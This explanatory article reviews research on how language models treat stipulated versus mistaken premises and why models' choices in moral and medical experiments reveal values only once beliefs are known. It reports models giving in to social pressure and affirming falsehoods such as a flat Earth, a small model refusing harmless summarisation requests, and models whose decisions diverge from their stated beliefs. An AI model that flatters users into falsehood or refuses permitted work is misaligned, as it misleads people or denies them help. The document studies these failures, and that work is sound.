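By the same reasoning, a model can be firm about the shape of the Earth because its training data would look very different if the Earth were flat.

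### Pressure to agree

In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) tested how firmly models reject false claims when a user keeps insisting on them. The five claims were that the Earth is flat, that the Apollo landing was fake, that evolution is false, that Barcelona is the capital of Spain, and that 2 + 2 = 5. After a model rejected a claim, the researchers pressed it without offering any evidence for the claim itself. They appealed to friendship and trust, argued that the model only repeated its training data, used its earlier concessions against it, and criticised its way of arguing.

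Social pressure alone made all eight models tested in October 2025 give in, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Results varied more among eight newer models tested in February 2026. Asked to choose between its training texts and the user, DeepSeek Reasoner replied, "In this conversation, I choose to trust you. The Earth is flat." GPT-5 mini gave in on all five claims. Gemini 3 Pro declared evolution false, then retracted this when the user pressed it to confirm once more.

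In supplementary material from an earlier version of their study, Sokol and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 never gave way to the social pressure. GPT-5.2 held out for 65 turns, or 13 for each claim. The revised study used 20 turns for each claim, and every model gave way at least once, probably because of the added turns. The newer models gave way to philosophical arguments about whether a model can know anything.

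When asked to take a "first step" by agreeing that the Earth is flat, GPT-5.2 offered to accept this as "a stipulated premise for the purpose of our conversation" and reason from it, but refused to affirm it as a fact about the real world. This closely resembles Stalnaker's distinction between acceptance and belief. When asked to take the same step towards 2 + 2 = 5, Claude Opus 4.6 refused and described the request as manipulation. That was also reasonable, because the user wanted sincere agreement. It doesn't show that Opus would refuse an honest request to suppose that 2 + 2 = 5.

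Sokol and colleagues didn't count hypothetical answers as giving way, but the two were hard to tell apart. GPT-5 mini wrote, "For our purposes, The Earth is flat." DeepSeek Reasoner agreed to work within the user's assumptions and said its replies would not be claims about the world outside the conversation. The supplementary material lists both responses as giving way, although each sounds similar to the offer GPT-5.2 made. The clearest difference is that GPT-5.2 also said what it would not affirm.

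In the main result, a model counted as giving way if it endorsed the false claim or suspended judgement about the true one in at least one of five runs. The study therefore shows that a long enough argument can make every model give way, but not how often this happens. In a separate test, the researchers gave GPT-5.2 a "friendly" personality, and after extended pressure it withdrew its judgement about the Moon landing. When pressed for a number, it offered 50 per cent to express that it had no view. Suspending judgement about such a well-documented event is a serious lapse, but the model did not say that the landing was fake.

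### What developers ask of their models

The published rules do not require a model to reject a stipulation for the sake of honesty. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude applies its honesty norms to sincere assertions. Arguing a side, persuasive writing and role-play that the user has set up do not count as lying. Neither does answering within a framework that is clear from context, such as explaining what a religious teaching means to believers. A model that reasons from the premise that the Earth is flat, when a user asks it to suppose so, is well within these rules.

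*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced the five values around which OpenAI organised its October 2026 Model Spec. One of them, honesty and transparency, requires a model to give a true account of its knowledge, actions and doubts, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). A model can accept a premise for the sake of argument without misreporting any of these. Under the new rules, models should also use context to work out what people intend. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, summarises the advice for ambiguous requests as covering every reading where possible and asking for clarification where needed. If a premise is not marked as hypothetical, that could mean giving one answer for the scenario and another for the real world.

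OpenAI is much stricter about actions. A model must treat the side effects of its actions as real unless explicitly instructed otherwise, even if the task looks like a simulation or evaluation or is described as one. Suppose a user tells an agent that a company's database is imaginary and asks it to delete the records. The agent can accept the statement when discussing the scenario, but the statement alone doesn't permit it to ignore damage the deletion might do to other systems. Mowshowitz finds it odd that the rule mentions only side effects, since direct effects must be real if side effects are.

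These rules describe how the companies want their models to behave, but the models don't always comply. When OpenAI tested its models against an earlier edition of the Model Spec, the later GPT-5 models had compliance rates in the mid-to-high 80 per cent range.

### Can a model do both?

The harm to users when models reject premises is a reason for models to accept them more readily. If a model rejects the premise, a historian can't use it to explore how a war might have gone, a teacher can't use it to set a syllogism about walking whales, and a user can't discuss this morning's news with it. Users also know things about their own circumstances that aren't in any training data, and a model that demands proof of those things can't help with them.

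The argument for accepting premises less readily is that mistakes can be dangerous and people can abuse hypotheticals. Anyone can ask for an article from a world where vitamin C cures malaria, delete the first line and post the rest. A model can also extend a premise beyond the purpose for which it was accepted. In one of Sokol and colleagues' conversations, GPT-4o agreed that the Earth was flat, then described a sun circling overhead like a lamp without marking the account as fiction.

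The two arguments concern different prompts, so they conflict only when a model can't tell which kind it has received. Let s be the probability that a user means a false statement as a stipulation, c the cost of correcting a stipulation and m the cost of going along with a mistake. If the model must do one or the other, accepting the premise is better when

s × c > (1 − s) × m

which is the same as s > m / (m + c). If going along with a medical mistake is 20 times as costly as spoiling an exercise, the model should accept only when s is above about 95 per cent. A bare statement that vitamin C cures malaria falls well short of that, while "Suppose that" at the start of the sentence should clear it easily.

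A developer who makes a model more agreeable in general will improve its handling of stipulations but worsen its handling of mistakes. The model can improve at both if it gets better at judging whether a premise is a stipulation or a mistake. It can also often avoid choosing between accepting and rejecting a premise by answering within it and adding a correction, such as that vitamin C does not really cure malaria. In a conversation this takes one extra sentence, but it is impossible in an experiment that allows only a one-word reply.

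There is decent evidence that models can make the distinction. GPT-5.2 made it in a single reply about the flat Earth. In Jeripity Venkata's experiments, the commercial models adopted nearly every false sentence that stood alone, and ignored most of them when told to use their own knowledge. But those prompts gave explicit instructions. The friendly version of GPT-5.2 also shows that even a capable model can abandon a fact when its instructions favour agreement.

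A model that accepts more false premises doesn't necessarily refuse fewer harmless requests. In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026) tested Apple's on-device model for app developers, which has roughly 3 billion parameters. It confidently answered 69 per cent of 110 questions with false premises, yet refused to summarise 18 per cent of 310 harmless texts. Three other small models answered between 7 and 26 per cent of the same questions and refused none of the texts. This is only indirect evidence, because refusing to summarise a text isn't the same as rejecting a hypothetical.

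*Do Large Language Models Defend Their Beliefs Consistently?* proposes a standard that a model can meet however agreeable it is. On average, a model shouldn't defer to a challenge more often when it is confident in its answer than when it is unsure. A similar standard for stipulations would require a model to accept a false claim more often when a user introduces it with "suppose" than when the user sincerely asserts it. Du and colleagues came closest to testing this. They presented the same false facts in both forms, but their follow-up question didn't make clear whether it was about the real world or the supposed one.

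Experimenters can make it clear to the model which premises are stipulations. If they don't, a model that challenges "the medicine works for certain" may be making the best possible guess about what the user needs.

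## Why can choices not reveal values unless beliefs are known?

Researchers often infer what a model values from what it chooses. Suppose a prompt says that a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and that pushing one person into its path will kill that person but certainly save the five. If the model chooses each option about half the time, a researcher would probably conclude that it considers causing one death as bad as failing to prevent five. That conclusion follows only if the model accepted that the push would certainly work.

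### One choice, many explanations

In decision theory, a rational chooser picks the action with the lowest expected loss:

choice = the action a that minimises Σ P(s) × L(a, s)

Here s is a possible state of the world, P(s) is the probability the chooser assigns to it, and L(a, s) is how bad the chooser considers the result of action a in that state. P represents beliefs and L represents values, but an observer sees only the action. Because the formula multiplies P by L, a difference in values can cancel a difference in beliefs, so many combinations of the two predict the same choice. Economists call this an identification problem.

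In the trolley case, let a death that the model fails to prevent count as 1, and let w be the weight on the death it causes. Let q be the model's own probability that the push works. Pushing has an expected loss of w + 5(1 − q), since the five die as well if the push fails. Not pushing has a loss of 5. If the model is indifferent, the two are equal:

w + 5(1 − q) = 5, so w = 5q

If a model is indifferent about pushing, a researcher who assumes q = 1 will infer w = 5. But if the model uses q = 0.4, its w is only 2. With q = 0.2, a model that counts all deaths equally would also be indifferent, and with any lower q it would refuse to push. Either way, the researcher would report that the model strongly objects to killing, when it was only counting expected deaths.

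Asking more questions of the same kind doesn't separate the model's values from its beliefs. Suppose the researcher varies the number of people the push would save until the model is indifferent. That number is w/q, which is 5 whether the model has w = 5 and q = 1 or w = 2 and q = 0.4. If q also falls as the number rises, because it is harder to believe that a push would save a thousand people, the model will appear to value each additional life less.

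### People doubt the stated outcomes too

Psychologists faced this problem before anyone gave moral dilemmas to language models. Most people approve of switching a trolley to a side track where it will kill one person, but not of pushing someone off a footbridge to stop it. Since the stated deaths are the same, researchers usually looked to people's emotions or principles to explain the different judgments. But a switch diverting a trolley is also easier to believe than a body stopping one.

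*Pushing Moral Buttons* (Greene, Cushman and colleagues, 2009) uses the term "unconscious realism" for when people replace a dilemma's unrealistic assumptions with more realistic ones without noticing. This is the human version of silent substitution. The researchers gave versions of the footbridge dilemma to people in public places in New York and Boston. The text stated that the victim and his heavy backpack would be enough to stop the trolley, and the instructions asked people to suspend disbelief. Of 664 people, 31 said they couldn't or wouldn't do so, and the researchers excluded them.

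The others rated how acceptable the action was, then estimated how likely the real-world result was to be as described, worse or better. People who thought a worse result more likely rated the action less acceptable, even though they had supposedly suspended disbelief. The link was stronger in a second experiment with 366 people and different dilemmas.

Even after controlling for these doubts, Greene and colleagues found that people objected more when the agent's own muscles moved the victim, as in a push, than when a switch opened a trapdoor. The researchers also warn that people may have chosen their estimates to justify ratings they had already given. And because the question was about the real world, someone who had fully accepted the dilemma could still have answered that such a push would probably fail.

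In *Decisions in moral dilemmas*, Shou and Song (2017) tested whether people were justifying their choices. In their car dilemma, a truck driver can hit a bystander to avoid knocking a car with five people off a cliff. In their hostage dilemma, a gangster will shoot five hostages unless the subject pushes an innocent man, James, off a cliff. The 401 people in their second study read exactly who "will die" and who "will not die" under each option, and estimated the probability of each outcome. The table gives the average estimates implied by the published regression results.

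| Outcome that the text presented as certain | Car dilemma (%) | Hostage dilemma (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The five survive if the subject kills the one | 74 | 40 |
| The one dies if the subject kills him | 80 | 86 |
| The five die if the subject does not kill | 74 | 68 |
| The one survives if the subject does not kill | 62 | 40 |

Some people gave their estimates before choosing. Others had a third option in which nobody died. About nine in ten of them took it, so they had no reason to defend either of the original options. The estimates were similar in all the groups, which is good evidence that people weren't simply making them up to fit their choices.

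The estimates also predicted the choices. Among subjects given only two options, 73 per cent judged killing the one morally better in the car dilemma, compared with 41 per cent in the hostage dilemma. In the text of both dilemmas, killing the one leaves five survivors instead of one. On average, subjects estimated that it would leave about 3.9 survivors instead of 1.9 in the car dilemma, but 2.1 instead of 2.0 in the hostage dilemma. Someone with these estimates who cared only about the number of survivors would have had almost no reason to kill the one in the hostage dilemma.

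Shou and Song still conclude that beliefs can't fully explain the choices, because nearly everyone's estimates favoured killing, including those of people who chose not to kill. An error in their printed formula for expected survivors weakens this argument. The formula subtracts the chance that people survive unexpectedly, such as the hostages living although nobody pushed James, when it should add it. For the average hostage estimates, it gives 1.9 expected survivors for pushing and −1.2 for not pushing, which makes pushing look far better than the subjects' estimates imply. In the second study, the dilemma people had read no longer significantly predicted their choices once the researchers controlled for the estimates, although it still did in the first study, which had 112 people.

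Shou and Song compare their result to a "failure to accept the task", a phrase from 1950s research on syllogisms in which subjects showed belief bias.

*Certain Outcomes, Uncertain Intuitions* (Ryazanov, Knutzen and colleagues, 2018) summarises seven studies with 968 people. Subjects again substituted their own estimates for the outcomes that researchers had stipulated, and these estimates influenced their moral judgements. The longer account, *Intuitive Probabilities and the Limitation of Moral Imagination* (2018), suggests that some features of a dilemma that seem to matter morally, such as whether the agent intends the harm, may affect judgements partly by changing how likely the outcome seems.

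Some of the doubt may come from how people read the word "will". Shou, Olney and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of uncertainty and ambiguous outcome phrasing on moral decision-making*, confirmed the link between estimates and choices with 84 people and 18 common dilemmas. They then compared two ways of stating the outcomes. People were less inclined to favour killing the one when the text used "will" than when it gave a probability of 100 per cent. Earlier research had suggested that many people use "will" for what they expect, even if they don't consider it certain. On that reading, a subject who estimates 80 per cent hasn't rejected the premise, because the text never ruled out failure.

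### Fitting beliefs and costs to medical decisions

Choices do reveal something about values if the researcher knows the chooser's probabilities. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tried this with language models. They used medical cases involving structural heart disease, diabetes, fever in young children, and crying in young children. They tested DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Scout, and GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, counting the two GPT-5 settings as separate models.

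In one conversation, a model read a description of a patient and gave the probability that the patient had the condition. In another, it read the same description and chose to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. If p is the model's stated probability, the expected losses are:

diagnose: (1 − p) × c(FP)

rule out: p × c(FN)

defer: c(defer)

Here c(FP) is the cost of a false positive, c(FN) the cost of a false negative, and c(defer) the cost of putting off the decision. Real choices are never perfectly regular, so the researchers assumed that a model chooses action a with probability

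Pr(a) = exp(−loss(a)) / Σ exp(−loss(b))

where the sum runs over all three actions b. An action with a lower expected loss is then more likely, but not certain. They searched for the costs that made the observed choices most probable. Only the ratios between costs have a meaning, such as how many false positives are as bad as one false negative, because multiplying all the costs and the randomness by the same number predicts the same choices.

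To measure how well this description fitted, they counted how often a model made the choice with the lowest expected loss, given its stated probabilities and fitted costs. They then repeated this with a probability added to the decision prompt. In one version it was the model's own estimate from the separate conversation, and in another it was the true probability, taken from patient data or from clinicians' model of the illness. The table gives the percentage of choices that had the lowest expected loss.

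| Model | No probability supplied | Own estimate supplied | True probability supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 74.6 | 100.0 | 99.2 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 82.2 | 86.9 | 89.8 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 73.1 | 94.5 | 98.8 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61.3 | 85.0 | 90.6 |

Supplying a probability therefore made every model's choices more consistent overall. The figures without a probability are harder to interpret, because in some tasks the models deferred almost every time. A model that always defers fits the formula perfectly with a deferral cost near zero, but its choices reveal little about how it weighs the two errors. This may be why GPT-5 with minimal reasoning scored 98.6 per cent on diabetes with no probability supplied and only 83.0 per cent with the true one.

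The models' stated values could not replace values fitted to their choices. When the researchers had each model state the costs it would use for a type of case, those costs predicted only 24 to 58 per cent of its choices. The models tended to exaggerate how much worse they considered a false negative than a false positive.

### A supplied probability changed the values too

Stating a probability in the prompt solves the problem of not knowing a model's beliefs if it changes the belief q and leaves the costs w alone. In Yamin and colleagues' experiment, adding a probability also changed the fitted costs substantially. The models deferred less, as if the cost of deferring had risen relative to the cost of an error.

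This happened even when the probability was the model's own estimate. That estimate adds no new evidence about the patient, so a model with fixed beliefs and values should have made the same decisions with or without it.

The researchers also checked whether they could predict how much supplying the true probability would help. They took each model's original choices, costs and stated beliefs, replaced the beliefs with the true probabilities, and calculated how much this should reduce the harm from its errors. Across the tasks, models and ways of scoring the errors, the correlation between the predicted and actual improvements was −0.26, meaning that the true probability tended to help slightly less where it was predicted to help more.

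When they also replaced the original costs with costs fitted to the new decisions, the correlation rose to 0.75. Some increase was inevitable, because this second prediction used costs estimated from the decisions whose results it was predicting. The first prediction did not, so its failure is more informative. The constant deferring probably contributed to that failure, since a model with a deferral cost near zero should keep deferring whatever probability it is given, and these models did not.

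The effects of instructions about values were more predictable. When the prompt specified the costs to use, predictions that changed only the costs had a correlation of 0.56 with the actual improvements. The correlation was 0.91 when the predictions used the costs that the models seemed to have adopted. But the models often moved only part of the way to the specified costs or went past them, and sometimes they moved the wrong way. GPT-5 moved the wrong way in 12.5 per cent of settings with high reasoning and 25 per cent with minimal reasoning.

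The shift in costs may reflect a change in how the model interpreted the question rather than a change in its values. The prompt didn't offer deferral as an option with a cost. It asked, "Can you make a decision about whether or not the patient is likely to" have the condition. Without a probability, a careful reader might well answer "no". When the prompt states that the probability is 80 per cent, anyone can tell whether the condition is likely, so "yes" is the natural answer even for someone who would never diagnose a real patient on that basis. The fitting procedure can record this change in interpretation only as a higher cost of deferring.

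Whichever explanation is right, adding the probability was not a clean intervention, which would change one factor and leave the others as they were. In the trolley case, suppose that w = 2 and q = 0.4, and the researcher adds "The push has a 100 per cent chance of working." If this changes only q, the model becomes indifferent when the push saves two people, and the researcher correctly infers that w = 2. But the sentence might also make the prompt look like an arithmetic exercise, so that the model treats all deaths equally. The model would then be indifferent when the push saves one person, and the researcher would infer that w = 1, which is correct for the revised prompt but wrong for the original.

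The prompt also described the supplied probabilities as "estimated", without naming who had estimated them, so they were not quite stipulations. A model could reasonably have combined a supplied figure with its own judgement. If it did, the fitted costs would reflect the difference between the supplied figure and the probability the model used. But this can't explain the result when the supplied figure was the model's own, because then there was little to combine.

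The fitted costs were stable against random errors in the stated beliefs. Adding noise that moved the beliefs by about 10 per cent on average changed the main cost ratios by no more than 2.5 per cent, and averaging five statements of each belief changed them by less than 2 per cent. But when a model rejects a premise, the resulting error is in one direction. If the model repeats the stipulated 100 per cent when asked but acts on 40 per cent, the inferred w will be two and a half times too high, however many answers the researcher averages.

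### Do models act on the probabilities they state?

The approach depends on a model basing its decisions on the probabilities it states. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this with the same models and types of medical case in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*. Their tests avoid the identification problem because they don't assume anything about how the models weigh different errors.

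If a model's stated probability of illness includes all the information about the illness that its decision takes from the description, then among patients given the same probability, such as 30 per cent, those it diagnoses as ill should be ill no more often than the others. In all 16 combinations of model and task, they were ill more often, so the decisions must have used information that the stated probabilities left out. The effect was small for GPT-5 with high reasoning, where knowing the decision as well as the probability reduced the error in predicting illness by about 5 per cent on average, compared with 15 per cent for Llama.

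The second test was whether choices moved in a consistent direction as the stated probability rose. They clearly did in 9 of the 16 combinations. Six more were compatible with this but less certain, and only Llama's choices on fever clearly violated it. For the best of these models, then, a stated probability is a fairly good guide to the belief behind a decision. But the researchers point out that a model could pass both tests and still misreport its beliefs, because the tests only rule out reports that don't fit the decisions.

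Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, reached a similar conclusion with nine models, including the newer GPT-5.6 Terra. They used 500 cases in each of three areas: screening for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game of hidden roles, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. They asked each model 16 questions about every case, some about probabilities and some about decisions. They then tried to explain all of a model's answers about a case with one hidden number, which they interpreted as the model's degree of belief.

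Asking directly for a probability worked well for the most capable models and poorly for the weakest. For the best models, a single stated probability had over 90 per cent of the predictive power of the belief inferred from all their other answers.

When a model reasons before answering, however, its belief can differ from one conversation to the next. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about a case several times, and asked for a probability repeatedly after each round of reasoning. About half the variation in the stated probabilities for the same case came from differences between the rounds of reasoning. If a researcher asks for a belief in one conversation and a decision in another, the model may reach a different belief in each.

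These tests used plausible descriptions of patients and games, which the models had no reason to reject and only had to judge. It is harder to get a model's own probability estimate when a prompt presents the outcome as certain, because the model can interpret a question about the chance of success as a request to repeat the stipulation.

### Applying a threshold

A researcher can also try to fix the values and observe the beliefs. When there are only two actions, and acting is right if some event occurs, the costs set a threshold probability for acting, just as they did for accepting a premise that might be a mistake:

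p* = c(FP) / (c(FP) + c(FN))

*Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a university deciding whether to support a student who may drop out. Unnecessary support costs 100 and failing to prevent a dropout costs 1,000, so the university should offer support if the probability of dropping out is above 100/1,100, or about 9 per cent.

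Smolin and Wilder gave models equivalent instructions in three forms: a probability threshold, a statement of how bad each of the two errors is, and a bet. For example, a model should act above a probability of 10 per cent if it is told to do so, if it is told that a missed case is nine times as bad as a false alarm, or if it is offered a bet that wins nine points or loses one. The thresholds ranged from 5 to 33 per cent. Of the three models whose thresholds they show in detail, GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to following the instructions. The thresholds that Qwen3 32B and Gemma 3 4B used changed with the wording, and models often acted only at a higher probability when the action was a bet.

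A researcher who used only bets might conclude that the weaker models dislike risk. For that reason, Smolin and Wilder decline to call the difference irrational. But a researcher who used only thresholds would draw a different conclusion about the same models' preferences.

Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues found more basic problems in six small models (2 to 12 billion parameters). They used 200 cases from 20 datasets on subjects such as finance, medicine and education. Each model first estimated the probability of an event from the evidence alone. It then saw the same evidence along with how bad each error would be, and gave both a probability and a decision.

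When the models answered without reasoning first, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they had just stated. Their probabilities also shifted once the costs appeared, by 0.16 to 0.24 after allowing for random variation, although costs are not evidence about whether a student will drop out. Reasoning step by step reduced the contradictions to between 5 and 8 per cent for three of the larger models, but in most of the six models it did much less to keep the probabilities stable.

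In the experiment with GPT-5, adding a probability changed the model's apparent values. In these small models, adding stakes changed the beliefs themselves, so a belief measured without stakes is the wrong q to use when explaining a choice with stakes.

The models also often failed to notice when a prompt left out a cost that the decision depended on. In half the prompts, the researchers replaced one or both costs with an irrelevant detail, such as how long the intervention would take. They asked the models which costs, if any, were missing from each prompt. Without reasoning first, the models answered correctly between 11 and 43 per cent of the time. If a model makes a decision despite a missing cost, it has to assume a value for that cost, and the researcher won't know what value it assumed.

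Fine-tuning helped with all of this. The researchers used each model's own estimates as targets, training it to keep its original probability and choose the action that followed from it. In the models trained to answer directly, the shift in beliefs fell to between 0.02 and 0.12. These models also contradicted their stated probabilities less often, even on subjects not covered in training. They did less well when the costs took an unfamiliar form, such as a bet after training on insurance. When training left out a whole class of these forms, 16 to 43 per cent of their decisions still contradicted their stated probabilities.

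## Did models take the questions in value-elicitation experiments as intended?

A model's answers can mislead researchers about its values. The model may doubt a premise, such as that a person pushed onto the track would stop a trolley. It may accept every premise but answer a different question from the one the researcher meant. Or it may react to details that shouldn't matter, such as which option comes first. Any of these could explain why a model changes its answer when a question is reworded, so the interpretation depends on exactly what the rewording changed.

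### From paired choices to exchange rates

In 2025, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues reported in *Utility Engineering* that language models have consistent preferences over a wide range of outcomes, from "You receive a kayak" to a 10 per cent fall in global poverty. They gave a model two outcomes, described them as "observations about the state of the world", and asked which implied state it would prefer. The model could answer only "A" or "B". They asked about each pair 20 times, ten times in each order.

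They then looked for a set of utilities, or numerical values, that would explain the choices. In their equation, the probability that a model prefers x to y is

P(x over y) = Φ[(μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))]

Here μ is the average utility of an outcome, σ² is how much that utility varies from one answer to the next, and Φ is the standard normal curve, which turns the result into a probability. If two outcomes have the same average utility, the model should choose each one half the time. On pairs not used in the fitting, GPT-4o's utilities predicted its preference 92.0 per cent of the time. The same procedure applied to random answers was right 50.3 per cent of the time, so GPT-4o's answers had some structure.

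To compare groups of people, the researchers varied the number of lives saved in each group and fitted a curve:

U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

N is the number of people, and a and b are constants for that group. An exchange rate is the number of people from one group whose rescue has the same utility as the rescue of one person from another. If two groups have the same slope a, setting their utilities equal gives

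N₂ / N₁ = exp[(b₁ − b₂) / a]

The exchange rate therefore depends on both the slope and the preference between the groups. If the gap b₁ − b₂ is 0.7, the exchange rate is about 2 with a slope of 1, but about 10 with a slope of 0.3. A model whose answers depend only weakly on the numbers has a shallow slope, so even a slight preference can produce an alarmingly large exchange rate.

Mazeika and colleagues reported that GPT-4o would trade roughly 10 American lives for 1 Japanese life, and roughly 10 Christian lives for 1 atheist life. They called such results morally concerning and added that a model might deny these preferences if asked directly.

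They also checked whether the utilities stayed similar when the language, spelling, option labels and phrasing changed, and found strong correlations throughout. But these changes didn't alter the outcomes being compared, so any ambiguity in the outcomes remained. A correlation over many outcomes can also stay high while the gaps between a few groups change enough to halve or double an exchange rate.

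### A rescue or a piece of news

A writer known as nostalgebraist reran some of these experiments with the released code and argued that models were not interpreting the question as intended. In a typical prompt, the two options were that 600 Christians are saved from terminal illness and that 500 Muslims are. The prompt's use of the word "observations" suggests that the question is which piece of news the model would rather hear. Someone who imagines a rescue will assume that choosing one group leaves the other to die, but the prompt doesn't state this.

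Like any other choice, a preference between pieces of news depends partly on beliefs. If V is how good the world is, the value of some news is

E(V | news) − E(V)

which is how much better the world seems after hearing it. Nostalgebraist's example was a malaria patient whose life is saved. In Nigeria, where malaria is common, this is simply good news. In the United States it also reveals that somebody caught malaria, and perhaps that an outbreak has begun. A model that valued all lives equally could sensibly prefer the Nigerian news.

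To remove the ambiguity, nostalgebraist made each option state what would be lost by choosing it. Choosing the 600 Christians now meant that the 500 Muslims died, and vice versa. The table shows how this changed GPT-4o's exchange rates. The last row follows from the rates nostalgebraist gave for each country against Japan.

| Exchange rate | Original wording | Cost stated |
|---|---|---|
| Christian lives per atheist life | 5.9 | 1.4 |
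| US lives per Japanese life | 6.2 | 1.7 |
| US lives per Nigerian life | About 12 | About 2 |

Given the noise in the method, nostalgebraist doubted that 1.4 could be told apart from 1.

Adding the cost also changed the question in other ways. Originally, one option mentioned only sick Christians and the other only sick Muslims, so the options gave different information about who was ill. With the cost included, both describe the same 1,100 sick people. Setting deaths beside rescues may also have drawn more attention to the numbers or made the ranking by religion more obvious. Any of these changes could have lowered the exchange rates. The replication is strong evidence that the size of the rates depends on the wording, and it makes it plausible that GPT-4o misunderstood the original question. It provides no evidence that GPT-4o disbelieved a premise, such as that the patients would be saved.

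### The first author's replies

Mantas Mazeika, the paper's first author, replied that he and his colleagues had meant the options as news, which the model would compare with a baseline state of the world. They had not designed the options to be mutually exclusive. He would not expect identical utilities if an option stated that the other group dies, because it would then describe a different world.

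If so, GPT-4o may have read the question exactly as intended, and the problem is how Mazeika and colleagues interpreted its answers. Being "willing to trade off" lives means being willing to sacrifice some of them, which a preference for one piece of news over another doesn't imply. They acknowledge a related limitation, that the prompts don't fix a baseline. For instance, a model that believes cancer has already been cured may see little value in observing that it has been. They say they found little distortion from this in practice.

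Mazeika also explained that his team had tried adding "who would otherwise die" to the description of the patients, to check that the models weren't drawing conclusions about the quality of health care in different countries. He said the utilities barely changed. The phrase rules out the possibility that American patients would have recovered anyway. Mazeika later argued that it also makes clear that only one group can be saved, but this is less convincing, because the phrase describes what happens to patients without help, not whether helping one group prevents helping the other. Nostalgebraist pointed out that the published chart of countries matched one that the released code produced from the version without the phrase. Mazeika thought the malaria example was irrelevant because people die of terminal illnesses everywhere.

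Nostalgebraist found that GPT-4o-mini, given a choice between $30 and saving one Muslim from terminal illness, chose the money 68 per cent of the time. Asked to explain, it described the money as a tangible benefit and said the other option lacked context, without mentioning that anyone would die. Mazeika could not reproduce this result and got the rescue more than 95 per cent of the time. When nostalgebraist tried again, the same prompt sometimes produced a split of about 60 to 40 for the money and sometimes about 90 to 10 for the rescue. With the options in the opposite order, the model had practically always chosen the rescue.

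The model's explanation was the most direct evidence that a model had misread the question, but the model made the choice it was explaining only some of the time. Mazeika also noted that models tend to rationalise their choices afterwards. However, once nostalgebraist stated the cost, GPT-4o-mini chose the rescue more than 99.9 per cent of the time, whichever option came first.

Mazeika's most important reply may have been his passing remark that exchange rates come much closer to 1 when models reason before answering, though he gave no figures. Reasoning might help a model work out what the question means, or it might prompt it to apply a norm of treating people equally. Either would move the rates closer to 1. The published rates describe one-letter answers given without reasoning, and no one should want a model to make decisions about lives that way.

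### Who "you" are, and what the odds are

The paper also describes GPT-4o as selfish because it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. The outcomes offered quality-adjusted life years (years of life weighted by health) to various people and to "you". In a smaller test on GPT-4o-mini, nostalgebraist found that the model valued these years most when they went to "you", less when the prompt added that "you" were an AI assistant, and less still when they went to "an AI assistant". If the model had already taken "you" to mean an AI, the addition should have made no difference.

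This is better evidence of misreading than the rates for religions and countries, since the extra words only identify who benefits. But those words might also raise doubt about the premise, because it isn't clear what a year of healthy life would mean for an AI assistant.

The effect of order is easier to deal with. When offered $3,000 or a car, GPT-4o answered "A" whichever option came first. When Mazeika and colleagues raised the sum to $10,000, it chose the money in both orders, and at $1,000 it chose the car in both. They interpret the constant "A" as expressing indifference. Averaging over the two orders improved the predictions of their fitted utilities, but it can't remove an ambiguity that is present in both orders.

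Two of their other experiments come closer to testing whether models accept stipulated facts. In one, models compared lotteries such as an even chance of $100 or nothing. More capable models valued a lottery closer to the average value of its possible results, which suggests that they more or less accepted the stated odds.

The other experiment used short chains of events, such as Bob having a 70 per cent chance of promotion if he works hard for it and a 20 per cent chance if he doesn't. The researchers tested whether a model valued hard work in line with its likely outcomes. When the odds were realistic, the fit improved as models became more capable. It was much worse, and did not improve, when the odds were changed so that hard work made promotion less likely. The paper's description doesn't make clear whether the models saw these unrealistic odds. If they did, they probably relied on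 what they already knew about hard work, which would be silent substitution. If only the fitting procedure used the odds, a poor fit is to be expected, because the equation had the wrong numbers in it.

### The same method on newer models

In October 2025, a writer called Arctotherium applied a similar method to newer models in *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated*. According to a cross-post, *Frontier LLM Race Sex Exchange Rates*, only one of the tested models was roughly egalitarian across race and sex, so the pattern was not unique to GPT-4o.

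The update has the same ambiguity as the original, however, and the cross-post refers readers to the criticisms by nostalgebraist and others. Some of the results also look like reactions to wording. The exchange rates differed widely between "undocumented immigrants" and "illegal aliens", which are two names for much the same people. A model that valued the people themselves would give both names about the same rate, unless it took the choice of name as a hint about the person asking.

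### Asking for advice about a trolley

Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl reported in 2025 that a reasoning model from OpenAI gave more utilitarian answers than GPT-4o, meaning it more often approved of killing one person to save several. In a very short prompt, they reminded the model that it knew the trolley problem, asked "Should I pull the lever?", and requested a yes or no and the number of people who would die.

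Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, repeated the study with four models and varied the prompt. One variant described the scenario instead of naming it, another replaced "Should I" with "Is it morally permissible to", and a third only changed "Yes or No" to "No or Yes". He collected 100 answers for each combination, and the table gives the percentage of "yes" answers.

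| Model | Trolley: original | Trolley: described | Trolley: "permissible" | Footbridge: original | Footbridge: described | Footbridge: "permissible" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14 | 100 | 99 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 100 | 100 | 7 | 0 | 92 |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 2 | 71 | 53 |
| o3 (reasoning) | 86 | 94 | 97 | 5 | 43 | 9 |

Himmelreich reports that rewording the question shifted responses by 69 to 100 percentage points. When the question used "Should I", GPT-4o said "yes" to pulling the lever only 14 per cent of the time. This didn't reflect a moral objection, because it said "no" only 17 per cent of the time and refused or gave no clear answer in the other 69 per cent of cases. He thinks "Should I" triggers the model's safety training because it asks for advice.

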